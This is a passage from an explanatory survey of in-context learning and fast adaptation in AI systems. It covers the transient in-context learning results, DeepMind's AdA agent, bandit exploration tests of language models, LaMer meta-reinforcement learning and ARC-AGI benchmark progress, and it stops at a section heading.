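Chan and colleagues had seen in-context learning weaken late in some of their runs, which stopped after 500,000 training steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) extended the training, running most experiments for up to 50 million steps. All the training sequences were bursty, so the network could have solved every one by finding the matching character in the input.

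In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the decline. Using more characters, or making some moderately more common than others, delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Making the network wider also slowed the decline, while making it deeper had no consistent effect. The most reliable remedy was a mild penalty on large weights, which seemed to stop the fading throughout the tests, but the network then memorized almost nothing.

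Singh and colleagues (2025) looked inside a two-layer transformer to see what had replaced the ability. Each training sequence had two labelled drawings before the question. To test the network, the researchers swapped the labels in the input. For example, if character X always had label 24 in training and Y always had 25, the input now labelled X as 25 and Y as 24, and the question was about X. A network that learns from the input would answer 25, while one that uses its memory of training would answer 24. Early in training, the network followed the input, but after about 20 million sequences it was using the old labels.

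After the switch, the network still relied partly on its input. It could pick the memorized label only if that label appeared somewhere in the input, even beside the wrong drawing. The switch changed the first layer but hardly changed the second, which contained the induction heads. Before the switch, the first layer's heads copied information about each drawing into the position of its label. Afterward they attended to their own position instead, so the second layer matched the drawing in question to a label that the network already associated with it. Heads that look like the top half of an induction circuit are therefore weak evidence that a network is learning from its input.

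The shared second layer may also explain why in-context learning appeared at all, even though another strategy eventually replaced it. Singh and colleagues trained the same kind of network on data with new labels in every sequence, so that it could succeed only by learning from the input. The network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had already ended up with the mixed strategy. In this small network, in-context learning developed more easily when the data allowed an alternative than when the data required it.

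Their analysis suggested that in-context learning would last if the examples and the question used exactly the same drawing. In the original data, the network had to match different drawings of the same character, which is harder than matching a drawing to a fixed label. When they made the drawings identical, in-context learning no longer faded. The same change worked in a 12-layer network over the period they tested.

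### Simple solutions first, accurate ones later

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the threshold and the fading together. They trained transformers on regression, classification and predicting the colors of balls drawn from urns. In each case, the network mostly behaved like a mixture of a memorizing and a generalizing predictor. With two colors of ball, the generalizing predictor uses the coin formula, (h + 1) / (n + 2). The memorizing predictor infers which training urn the balls probably came from.

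Their explanation treats training as a contest between accuracy and simplicity. In slightly simplified form,

log odds of memorizing = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

- N is the amount of training so far.
- ΔL is how much better the memorizing predictor does on the training tasks.
- ΔK is how much more complex it is, after an adjustment for the kind of network.
- γ and α are constants that control how quickly the evidence from training builds up. This α has nothing to do with the one for character frequencies.

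Complexity here is the length of the shortest program, as in Chollet's formula. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it with file-compression software.

Early in training, when N is small, the simpler, generalizing predictor dominates. As N grows, the memorizing predictor's better accuracy counts for more, until that predictor dominates instead. With made-up values of γ = 1, α = 0.5, ΔL = 0.01 and ΔK = 20, the two sides balance when √N × 0.01 = 20, or after 4 million steps. If a longer list of tasks doubles the extra complexity to 40 and halves the advantage in accuracy to 0.005, they balance after 64 million steps, 16 times as long. A network trained for 10 million steps would then memorize with the shorter list and generalize with the longer one. An experimenter who stopped there would see a threshold in the number of tasks, but the ability to generalize would fade with the longer list too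 if training continued past 64 million steps.

After Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three constants, the formula predicted the networks' behavior very closely in all three settings. It also led them to dispute one part of the earlier regression result, Raventós and colleagues' finding that above the threshold, more training only brought a network closer to the generalizing predictor. They saw a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks, though by their formula the time this takes can grow without limit if the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

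The formula also fits the experiment with identical drawings. If memorizing is no more accurate than looking at the input, ΔL is zero and memorizing never takes over. The slow progress on data that required in-context learning is harder to explain. If in-context learning appeared early only because it was simpler, removing the alternative shouldn't have made it so hard to find. The formula compares complete solutions and leaves out how training builds them. The two-layer experiments suggest that some solutions depend on parts that develop for another purpose. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) summarizes another explanation, in which looking at the input is more accurate for rare classes at first and memory becomes more accurate once the network has seen enough of each class. More than one of these explanations may be right, since the experiments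 use different tasks and networks.

### What the Bayesian theory adds

Raventós and colleagues called their networks "non-Bayesian", while Wakayama and Suzuki say that in-context learning is provably Bayesian. Most of this disagreement is about the prior, the set of tasks that a predictor treats as possible before it sees any examples. Above the threshold, the regression networks acted like a Bayesian predictor that treats every rule as possible, not just the rules on the training list. Wurgaft and colleagues add that even the choice between these two priors can count as Bayesian if the learner starts out favoring simple solutions.

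Wakayama and Suzuki divide the error of in-context learning into two parts:

error = gap from the ideal predictor + uncertainty that the ideal predictor still has

The ideal predictor's earlier answer of 2.8 reflects the remaining uncertainty. One noisy example is not enough to determine the rule, and no amount of earlier training can change that. If the prompt could come from several types of task, the ideal predictor's uncertainty about the type shrinks exponentially as examples arrive, leaving the difficulty of the task itself.

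Training can reduce only the gap from the ideal predictor. If N is now the number of training prompts, p their length and m the number of features that the network computes, then, leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap is at most about

(error from having only m features) + m / (pN) + 1 / N

With 100 features and 10,000 prompts of ten examples each, the last two terms are 0.001 and 0.0001. Making each prompt 100 times longer cuts the first to 0.00001 but leaves the second unchanged. In this theory, longer prompts can't fully make up for having fewer different prompts. The gap can also grow when the model is used on inputs that differ from those in training.

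The theorem covers a much simpler system than a language model. Its transformer gives every example equal attention, so it can't contain an induction head, which has to pick out particular positions. Each training prompt also has a newly drawn task, so the theorem doesn't cover training on a short, repeated list of tasks, where memorizing and generalizing compete.

### Scale, data and frontier models

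In these experiments, a transformer with two layers could learn in context, so scale is not necessary. Scale is not sufficient either, since a 12-layer transformer failed to learn from its input when the data had the wrong properties, and below the threshold for regression, more training on the same tasks made generalization worse. Network size had mixed effects. Larger networks needed more tasks before they generalized, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that widening certain layers led to more memorizing. But the wider networks in the 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues kept the ability to learn in context for longer, possibly because the two strategies competed less for space. The data had the clearest influence, though network design, weight decay and training length also mattered.

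Scale still matters in language models. GPT-3's eight versions trained on the same mixture of text, and the larger ones often gained more from examples. Size probably helps because a language model has to handle thousands of kinds of task, often with complicated inputs, while each small network learns only one, such as matching characters or fitting lines. Branwen's scaling hypothesis always relied on varied data as well as scale. The small experiments support the part about data, and they suggest that a larger network trained on repetitive data might not have been able to learn from examples.

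*From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that strong evidence about the mechanism would include a circuit that predicts the ability, experiments showing that removing the circuit removes the ability and restoring it brings the ability back, and a simple mathematical model that predicts the threshold. Work on small transformers has produced something close to each of these, although in different networks and tasks. For frontier models, most of the evidence from these papers is that similar heads exist and that they form at about the time the ability appears.

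The findings about data probably carry over better than the details of the circuits. Ordinary text has the properties that helped in-context learning in Chan and colleagues' experiments, including bursts of rare words, words with several meanings and a very large number of uncommon items. Chan and colleagues also suggest collecting data with these properties in fields other than language, which would make in-context learning there partly designed rather than emergent.

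Fading is the hardest result to apply to frontier models. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models in their 2023 study, and they suggested that the variety of natural language might explain why nobody had reported fading in those models. In the two-layer experiment, the network had to label each character roughly 1,500 times before it relied mainly on memory. Much of what appears in a language model's training text, such as the name of a minor figure in a novel, never comes up that often. Fading seems more likely where developers train a model for a long time on a small, repeated set of material, and they could not detect it from the training loss, which would keep falling.

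## Agents trained on purpose to adapt

A network that can solve its training tasks by either memorizing or adapting may learn to do either. Developers who want it to adapt can try to prevent memorizing by supplying more tasks than the network could memorize. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team did this on a very large scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The team trained an agent called AdA that learns new tasks in a simulated 3D world within minutes, while its weights stay fixed. The method comes from the 2016 bandit experiments, but it replaces the slot machines with a generator that can produce more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks.

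### A world with hidden rules

The world, XLand, contains walls, cubes, spheres and pyramids in black, purple or yellow, and AdA sees it through a low-resolution first-person camera. Each task sets a goal, such as holding a black cube, and AdA earns reward while it meets the goal. Each task also has rules that turn some objects into others. For example, a rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come near each other. AdA often can't see all of the rules.

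In a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA has to hold a black cube, but there is none at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects that the first rule needs. A player can find out which pair creates the cube only by trying, and a wrong guess can ruin the attempt.

AdA therefore gets several attempts, or trials, of 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets after every trial, but AdA keeps its memory until the episode ends. In training, an episode had one to six trials of the same task. A ruined first trial can still be useful, because AdA can avoid the wrong pair in the second.

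Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy to teach an agent anything, so the team tried two automatic methods for choosing useful ones. One compares AdA's scores on a new task with those of a dummy player that does nothing, to decide whether AdA could learn from it. The other keeps an archive of tasks on which AdA seems to fall furthest short of what it could achieve. It measures this shortfall only on the last trial, so a task that AdA fails at first but soon works out tends to drop out of the archive. Both methods did far better than random selection, and the archive did best when AdA had many trials. The selected tasks became more complex as training went on, although neither method selected for complexity directly.

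AdA's memory is a transformer that in most experiments could use about 1,800 time steps, or four minutes of play. An ordinary recurrent network of the same total size could not adapt in this world, even though recurrent networks had mastered the bandit games. When the team added an attention mechanism over the network's stored activations, it closed most of the gap with the transformer.

### AdA and human players

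The team tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks whose combinations of goals and rules had not appeared in training. On over 80% of the tasks, its score improved with more trials. With only one trial, it did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempts worse.

To compare AdA with people, the team wrote 30 new tasks by hand and recruited 100 players, who first practised on 23 others. A player's memory can't be wiped between episodes, so each player got only one episode of each task, with one, two, three, five or eight trials to solve it. The median scores of AdA and the players both rose with the number of trials, and on most tasks AdA's rose at least as steeply. AdA failed a few tasks that the players could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in XLand's training tasks.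 The players failed other tasks that AdA could solve, probably because those tasks were hard to control with a mouse and keyboard.

The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the team also compared the players and AdA each with their own best result. This corrects for the lag but also removes any real difference in skill. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how quickly AdA improves than of how well it plays.

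Prior experience is a bigger problem. AdA had trained in XLand for 100 billion steps, or at least a century of game time, while the players had 23 practice tasks and whatever they knew from ordinary life. Every test task used the same few shapes, colors and relations as the training tasks, so each was a new combination of familiar parts. In Chollet's terms, AdA started with much of the solution. It still had to find out which rules applied, and it did so in about as many trials as people needed.

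### Larger networks, longer memories and more tasks

The team varied the size of the transformer from 6 million to 265 million weights. Larger networks scored higher, and their advantage grew with the number of trials, so size improved adaptation more than it improved first attempts. Longer memories had a similar effect.

When trained from scratch, however, the largest network did much worse than one with 23 million weights. It overtook that network only when the team had it partly imitate a smaller, already trained agent for the first 4 billion frames of training.

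To test the effect of variety, the team trained agents on pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks. Those trained on the larger pool did better on new tasks, and the larger of two networks benefited more. The team suspects that large networks overfit even a pool of 200 million tasks. Two pool sizes are too few to reveal a threshold like the one in the regression experiments, but the results also suggest that more variety in training helps with new tasks.

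AdA also learned to adapt over roughly the time span that its training rewarded. When trained on episodes of up to six trials, it stopped improving after about 13 trials. When trained on episodes of up to 24 trials and given a longer memory, it kept improving in episodes of more than half an hour. A longer memory made no difference when the training episodes stayed short.

AdA is not a case of strict emergence, because the team designed its training to produce fast learning from trial and error. Its ability to learn from demonstrations comes closer, because it had never trained on them. When an expert agent controlled AdA's body for the first trial, AdA did better in the later trials than it did without the demonstration, though not as well as the expert.

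### Language models and the best arm

GPT-3 learned from examples that someone put in its prompt, whereas an agent exploring XLand or playing a slot machine has to produce its own examples by acting.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit task with five arms, one of which paid 60% of the time and the others 40%. They tried dozens of combinations of prompt and settings. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 gave up early on the best arm in more than 60% of its 500-pull runs.

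A simple player gets stuck in the same way. It tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the best average so far. If the best arm loses its first pull and another arm wins, the best arm has an average of zero. The other arm's average can never fall back to zero, so the player never returns to the best one. In simulations of 100 pulls, this player never pulled the best arm in the second half of the game in 48% of runs, compared with 2% for UCB, which gives a bonus to rarely pulled arms.

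GPT-4 did well only with a prompt that combined a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of how often it had pulled each arm and the arm's average reward. When a raw list of past pulls replaced the summary, GPT-4 lost track of the best arm in about five of 40 runs instead of one. A difference of four runs is weak evidence, but the 2016 networks had learned to keep a tally like the one in the summary, whereas the harness had to supply it to GPT-4.

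### How newer models explore

Newer models do better on simple bandits. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three models on a game with three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25. It measured regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the arms had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B had a regret of about 0.15, the same as UCB. OLMo-3.1-32B did worse, at 0.29 to 0.47.

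The researchers then named the worst arm "Highest" and the best one "Lowest". Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the game. OLMo's reached 1.00 in a version about recommending clothes, which means it chose the worst option practically every time. Gemini was much harder to mislead, although its regret reached 0.56 when the names drew on knowledge about clothes. The payouts in these games had no randomness, so a single pull of each arm would have revealed all the payouts. Some models did badly because they trusted the names and didn't collect any evidence.

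This failure comes from the model's priors rather than from its learning in general. In ordinary life, an option called "Highest" usually is the highest, and when the names were accurate, Qwen's regret fell almost to zero, well below UCB's. But a learner can't correct a wrong assumption if it never tests it.

Long reasoning before each choice helps models, but more with using evidence than with gathering it. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that reasoning brought models up to human levels of directed exploration in a bandit task with fixed odds, but not in one with changing odds.

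Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated the two skills more cleanly. A player has four buttons, one of which lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After two to 15 presses, the player has to name the odd button. The presses earn nothing, so a greedy player has no reason to stop looking. Some buttons may be unavailable on each press, and the best strategy is to press the available button that is currently most likely to be the odd one.

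People named the right button in about 61% of games, and the ideal player did so in 67.8%. The best language model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well as people. The researchers then measured how much each player lost by choosing presses badly and how much by drawing the wrong conclusions from them. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from badly chosen presses by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions as well as people or better, but every model chose its presses worse than people did.

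GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, shows the same weakness. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) had language models take noisy measurements and then pick an option. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.93 through exploration and 0.16 through choosing badly at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less through exploration (0.70) but more through its final choice (0.38), and the two models' picks were worth almost the same. GPT-6.1 Sol ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so it may explore better at its strongest settings.

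### Training a language model to use its failures

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied AdA's approach to a language model in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, using a method they call LaMer. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small model already trained on text, and gave it up to three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a note about what went wrong and what to try next. The note and a record of the failed attempt went into the prompt for the next attempt.

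Ordinary reinforcement learning treats every attempt as separate, so an attempt that fails but reveals something useful counts as a plain failure. LaMer also credits each attempt with part of the reward from later ones. By default, the score for a task is

reward in attempt 1 + 0.6 × reward in attempt 2 + 0.36 × reward in attempt 3

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop is a simulated online store.

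| Task | Notes on failures, no training | Best ordinary reinforcement learning | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 6.4 / 9.8 / 12.1 | 41.6 / 43.6 / 44.1 | 42.4 / 52.0 / 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 5.5 / 7.2 / 9.8 | 52.0 / 54.9 / 55.1 | 44.1 / 66.4 / 74.4 |
| Webshop | 2.7 / 3.3 / 3.5 | 73.4 / 74.6 / 75.2 | 67.8 / 84.4 / 89.1 |

LaMer's advantage after three attempts is about 12 percentage points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract has the last two the wrong way round.) On MineSweeper and Webshop, it did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on the first attempt. The scoring rule explains why training would accept this. If a solved MineSweeper board counts as 1, then LaMer's results are worth

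0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.080 = 0.604

and those of ordinary reinforcement learning

0.520 + 0.6 × 0.029 + 0.36 × 0.002 = 0.538

If only the first attempt counted, the order would be reversed, so the ordinary method is the better choice for a developer who needs the job done on the first try. AdA did not show this trade-off, at least compared with its single-trial baseline.

Some of the gain comes from avoiding plans that failed rather than from exploration, despite the paper's title. This must be the source of the improvement in Sokoban, where the player can see the whole board from the start. The notes were essential for this. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the records of earlier attempts, LaMer solved 34.8% of the Sokoban puzzles, fewer than ordinary reinforcement learning did. With only the notes, it solved 56.4%, slightly more than with both. But the table shows that notes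 do little for this model without training, so the harness alone does not explain the result.

The skill carried over to related tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of simulated household chore and tested them on two others. Agents trained with LaMer solved 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object and putting it somewhere, compared with 58.1% for agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. On tasks that involved placing two objects, the figures were 50.2% and 36.0%. Both methods used the same number of training attempts, but LaMer took about twice as long because its attempts have to run one after another.

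### An instruction that did not help

LaMer changes a model's weights. Leaving the weights alone and searching for an instruction that makes the model adapt better would take much less compute. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, using a model to predict individual people's choices. Each user counts as a task. The model reads some of a user's past choices, writes a description of that user, and uses it to predict how the user would categorize an article or rate a product.

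The researchers wrote an instruction for producing these descriptions, then had an automatic search rewrite it repeatedly, keeping the versions that worked best across a group of users. On 200 new users, the final instruction did no better than the original. It also did no better than an instruction from a search in which the researchers had deliberately given each user somebody else's history. On the rating task, putting some of the user's past ratings in the prompt worked clearly better than any description. On the categorization task, all the methods performed about equally.

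One interpretation from Byrne and colleagues is that a frozen model already adapts to raw examples, and the learned instruction adds little. They blame the search's objective, an average over many users that barely changed when the histories were swapped. On the categorization task, the difference was 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 11.7). That interval includes effects large enough to be useful, so the data do not establish that the objective was insensitive to the histories.

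Averaging over tasks can't fully explain the problem either, since the coin network and AdA also trained on averages. The coin network's predictions would have become noticeably worse if someone had swapped the coins halfway through each episode. The users' histories affected the score much less, so the search had little signal to guide it. The descriptions may also have left out useful information. For a bandit, the number of pulls and average payout of each arm contain everything useful about the past, but a few sentences about a person's tastes can easily omit that she never gives more than four stars.

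### Searching for the learning rule itself

Researchers designed AdA and LaMer to learn within an episode, but chose the outer learning rule themselves. *AI-GAs* (2019), by the computer scientist Jeff Clune, proposes automating much more of the design. Clune notes that learned parts of machine learning systems tend to replace hand-designed ones as computing power grows. He suggests building an "AI-generating algorithm" that searches for network designs, learning rules and training tasks all at once, rather than inventing the components of intelligence one by one and then trying to fit them together. His evidence that this can work is evolution, which produced human intelligence without a designer, though evolution also suggests that the search could require a great deal of computation.

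The Adaptive Agents Team describes AdA as combining two of Clune's three parts, because training produces its in-episode learning procedure and the curriculum chooses its tasks. People still wrote the task generator.

Junhyuk Oh and colleagues went further in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) with DiscoRL, a method that searches for the learning rule itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a formula written by researchers determines how an agent's weights change after it acts and receives rewards. DiscoRL replaces much of that formula with a second neural network, which takes the agent's actions, predictions and rewards as input and sets targets for its next update. Some of the agent's predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the search can also determine what is useful to predict. A population of agents learns many games under the current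 rule, and the search adjusts the rule to increase the rewards they receive.

Oh and colleagues used a search to find a learning rule, DiscoRL, that outperformed existing hand-designed rules on the standard collection of Atari games and also did well on games not used in the search. This is strong evidence that a search can improve on human-designed learning rules. But DiscoRL, like the DQN's rule, changes an agent's weights over many millions of frames. It therefore improves sample efficiency in the slow kind of learning, without producing an agent that works out a new game within its first few minutes.

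### What prediction does not reward

Broad training on text had already given language models a good deal of fast learning, and Byrne and colleagues' result suggests that it is hard to improve on this with a better instruction. Deliberate training has helped most where a model has to act before it can learn. When a model is trained to predict text, its guesses don't change the next word, so it is never rewarded for making a choice that brings useful information. It can still learn to imitate explorers it has read about, which may be why a hint helped GPT-4. AdA's and LaMer's training did reward choices that brought useful information, because a poor first attempt could lead to a better second one.

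The training of reasoning models could explain the pattern that Guiomar and colleagues found. If most of the models' practice problems already contain the information needed to solve them, training rewards the models for using evidence but seldom for looking for it. Developers publish too little about their training data for outsiders to check this.

So far, deliberate training has been shown to improve exploration only in settings similar to those used in training. AdA can experiment in XLand, but nobody has shown that it can do so elsewhere. LaMer starts from a broadly trained model, which gives it more to build on, but Jiang and colleagues tested it only on harder versions of the games it had practised and on similar household chores. They describe agents that can adapt to completely new environments as a possibility for future work.

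## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: learning a rule from a few examples

An agent in XLand has to find its own evidence, so it may fail because it explored badly or because it learned badly. Chollet's ARC puzzles require no exploration. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The test dates from 2019, before GPT-3, and AI systems did badly on it for years. Researchers can therefore use its scores to trace when AI systems became able to learn this kind of rule and what their developers had changed.

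### One puzzle

Here is a small puzzle in the same style. Letters stand for colors and dots for black cells.

```
          Pair 1     Pair 2     Pair 3     Test
Input     R R . .    . . . B    B . . .    R R . .
          R . . B    R . B B    B . R R    . . . G
          . . . B    R . . .    . . R R    . G G G

Output    R R . .    . . . B    . . . .    ?
          R . . .    . . B B    . . R R
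          . . . .    . . . .    . . R R
```

Many rules fit the first pair, such as keeping the red shape, the leftmost, the top one or the largest. In the second pair, a blue shape on the right stays, which eliminates the first two. In the third, the top shape disappears, which eliminates keeping the top one. "Keep the largest shape" fits all three pairs, so in the test grid the green shape should stay and the two red cells should disappear, even though no pair contains any green.

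Real puzzles use ten colors and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. They usually come with two to six example pairs, according to Case and Danger in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, and no two puzzles share a rule. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from March 2025, keeps this format but requires more steps of reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people take an average of about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

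The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, runs the tests and a yearly contest. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) lists 1,000 public training puzzles, 120 public evaluation puzzles and two hidden sets of 120. The Foundation uses the "semi-private" hidden set for its leaderboard and the "private" one to rank contest entries.

### Four years of larger models

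GPT-3 scored 0% when researchers simply gave it the puzzles. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations. By early 2024, language models had grown by a factor of more than 10,000 since then, but the best score by any method was around 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, the 2025 paper by Chollet and colleagues that introduced the harder puzzles.

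The Foundation concludes that scaling pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, failed on this test. In its view, a base model (one that answers without a long chain of reasoning) can only recall and blend patterns from its training data. It adds that the newest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

This claim is too strong if applied to learning in general. Base models adapt to examples in a prompt, and Breslow and colleagues found that two families of them learned rules for eight-bit strings. All-or-nothing scoring also penalizes long answers, as it did with GPT-3's sums. A model with an independent 99% chance of getting each cell right completes a 20-by-20 grid without a mistake in only about 2% of attempts. Still, people solve these puzzles easily, and the in-context learning that came from predicting text was evidently too weak to solve them, even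 in models much larger than GPT-3.

### Training on the puzzle itself

The first big improvement came from test-time training, which changes the model's weights during the test. In the 2024 contest, the ARChitects used it to score 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 set. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but could not win a prize because it did not publish its code.

Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, summarize how such systems work. Before the contest, the developers train a language model to read and write grids as text. For each new puzzle, the program then does roughly the following:

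1. It hides the output of one pair and uses the other pairs as examples. The puzzle above gives three practice questions this way, all with known answers.
2. It turns and flips the whole puzzle, which makes eight versions of each question, or 24 in all. Swapping colors consistently throughout the puzzle makes many more.
3. It trains the model on these questions by gradient descent, usually adjusting only a small set of added weights.
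4. The adapted model proposes answers for the test grid. The program ranks them by how probable the model finds each one when it sees the puzzle turned, flipped or recolored.

The system starts each new puzzle from its original weights, so it keeps nothing it learned from earlier ones. It learns fast if we count examples, but slowly if we count the many small corrections it needs. This way of learning was also clearly designed in. The turned and recolored copies supply a prior by teaching the model that a rule stays the same when the whole puzzle is turned.

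Some much smaller systems do surprisingly well without any pretraining on language. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles alone, including the example pairs from the test puzzles but not the test answers. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million weights, trained only on ARC data, with the two-dimensional layout of the grids built into its design. Training it and generating the answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor.

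Both figures are for public puzzles, which developers can test their designs on as often as they like. On ARC-AGI-2, Vakde's model fell to 7% and Cognizant's to about 17%. Vakde says that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training set. If so, a specialized network can get most of its priors from the training puzzles, and a high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require a large or generally capable model.

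### Working through a rule in words

The other improvement came from reasoning models, which are trained to work through many intermediate steps before answering. On the puzzle above, such a model can write down "keep the red shape", check it against the second pair, reject it and try another rule. Its weights stay fixed, so it keeps what it learns about the puzzle in the text it has written, which it can read back.

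On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a breakthrough by o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The version it tested scored 75.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at roughly $20 per puzzle, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. The cost is an estimate because OpenAI had not yet put the model on sale.

A newer model allows a cleaner comparison, because its users can turn the reasoning up, down or off. Qwen3.8-27B is an open model with 27 billion weights. Nguyen and Trinh report the Foundation's measurements of it on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles:

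| Reasoning setting | Score |
|---|---|
| Off | 1.5% |
| Low | 22.8% |
| Highest | 42.4% |

The weights are the same in all three rows, so the difference comes entirely from what the model does after it is given the puzzle. This is good evidence for the Foundation's view that the missing part was adaptation at test time.

The difference may not all come from learning. Someone who already knows how to multiply still does better with pencil and paper, and a model may likewise know the rule but need room to apply it cell by cell. Nguyen and Trinh found something similar when they trained Qwen3.8-27B on 37,201 examples to answer without any reasoning. It scored 2.08%. They then trained it further on all the official puzzles with published answers and tested it on five of those puzzles, where it got none of the nine test grids right. The training may have been ineffective, but a model that can't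 write out the answer to a puzzle it has practised must have some problem besides finding the rule.

Reasoning also takes a lot of text. The median chain of reasoning was about 38,000 tokens long on the public evaluation puzzles for which Nguyen and Trinh kept correct solutions from the model. When the model hit a limit of 64,000 tokens and had to answer at once, it was right only 8% of the time. So the model learns from as few examples as a person does, but it can generate as much text as a short book in the process.

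### From 3% to over 90% on ARC-AGI-2

Reasoning models' scores fell to almost zero on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. By the end of that year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize. In July 2026, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was above 90% at a negligible cost. The same month, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

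A harness can add a good deal to a model's own score. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes one that repeatedly writes and improves programs to solve a puzzle. By the company's own figures, it makes cheap models two to three times as good, and scores 34% with open models and 95% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The yearly contest is separate and has much tighter limits. An entry has 12 hours to work through all 240 hidden puzzles on four modest graphics processors, without internet access, so it can't call a commercial model. The 2025 winner, a team from NVIDIA called NVARC, scored 24.03% at 20 cents a puzzle. The Foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, working with the Fields Model Initiative in Vienna, won with 91.25%. Four teams passed 85%, the grand prize threshold, which no one had reached before. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports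 that all the winning systems are open source.

### What the contest systems had built in

NVARC's entry relied on 103,000 synthetic puzzles that the team generated before the contest. NVARC also lists 3.2 million altered versions in its published data. The team used the puzzles to train a language model with 4 billion weights, which then did test-time training on every hidden puzzle. NVIDIA presents the small model as a way to beat larger and more expensive ones, though much of the expense had moved to making the puzzles. The ARChitects, who came second with 16.5%, also trained on ARC-like puzzles. They say they changed how their model represents position, from a place in a line to a place on a two-dimensional grid.

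Case and Danger's system uses built-in knowledge and no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the example pairs, using hand-made detectors for basic concepts such as movement and counting. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, so the two evidently solved partly different puzzles.

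Nguyen and Trinh also entered the 2026 contest, and their paper lists what failed as well as what worked. They improved NVARC's puzzle model from an average of 28.96% to 33.06% on the semi-private set. Qwen3.8-27B, a general reasoning model, went from 26.81% to 44.03%, and a larger relative of it reached 56.67%. They did not repeat identical runs of the two general models often enough to estimate how much those scores vary. Still, the general models beat the one made for the puzzles after the same team had worked on them. That probably explains part of the rise in the contest's scores in 2026, since entrants had much better open models to start from. Much of the rise remains unexplained, because Chen's system scored nearly 35 points more than Nguyen and Trinh's best.

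Very little of the gain for Qwen3.8-27B came from further training. Nguyen and Trinh trained it on 1,036 of its own correct chains of reasoning, and the trained model scored 28.19% on its first run, less than 2 points higher than before. Most of the rest came from using the 12 hours better. For example, their program gave every puzzle one long attempt before it gave any puzzle a second.

They also had the model follow each answer with a short computer program for the rule, which they could run on the example pairs. In one test of the original model, 98 of 344 programs reproduced every pair, but only 76 of those were right on the test grid. The other 22 used wrong rules that happened to fit every pair, just as "keep the top shape" fits the first two pairs of the puzzle above. Checking against the pairs can't catch such a mistake, so the solver also needs some prior sense of which rules a puzzle-maker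 is likely to choose.

### General ability or familiar puzzles

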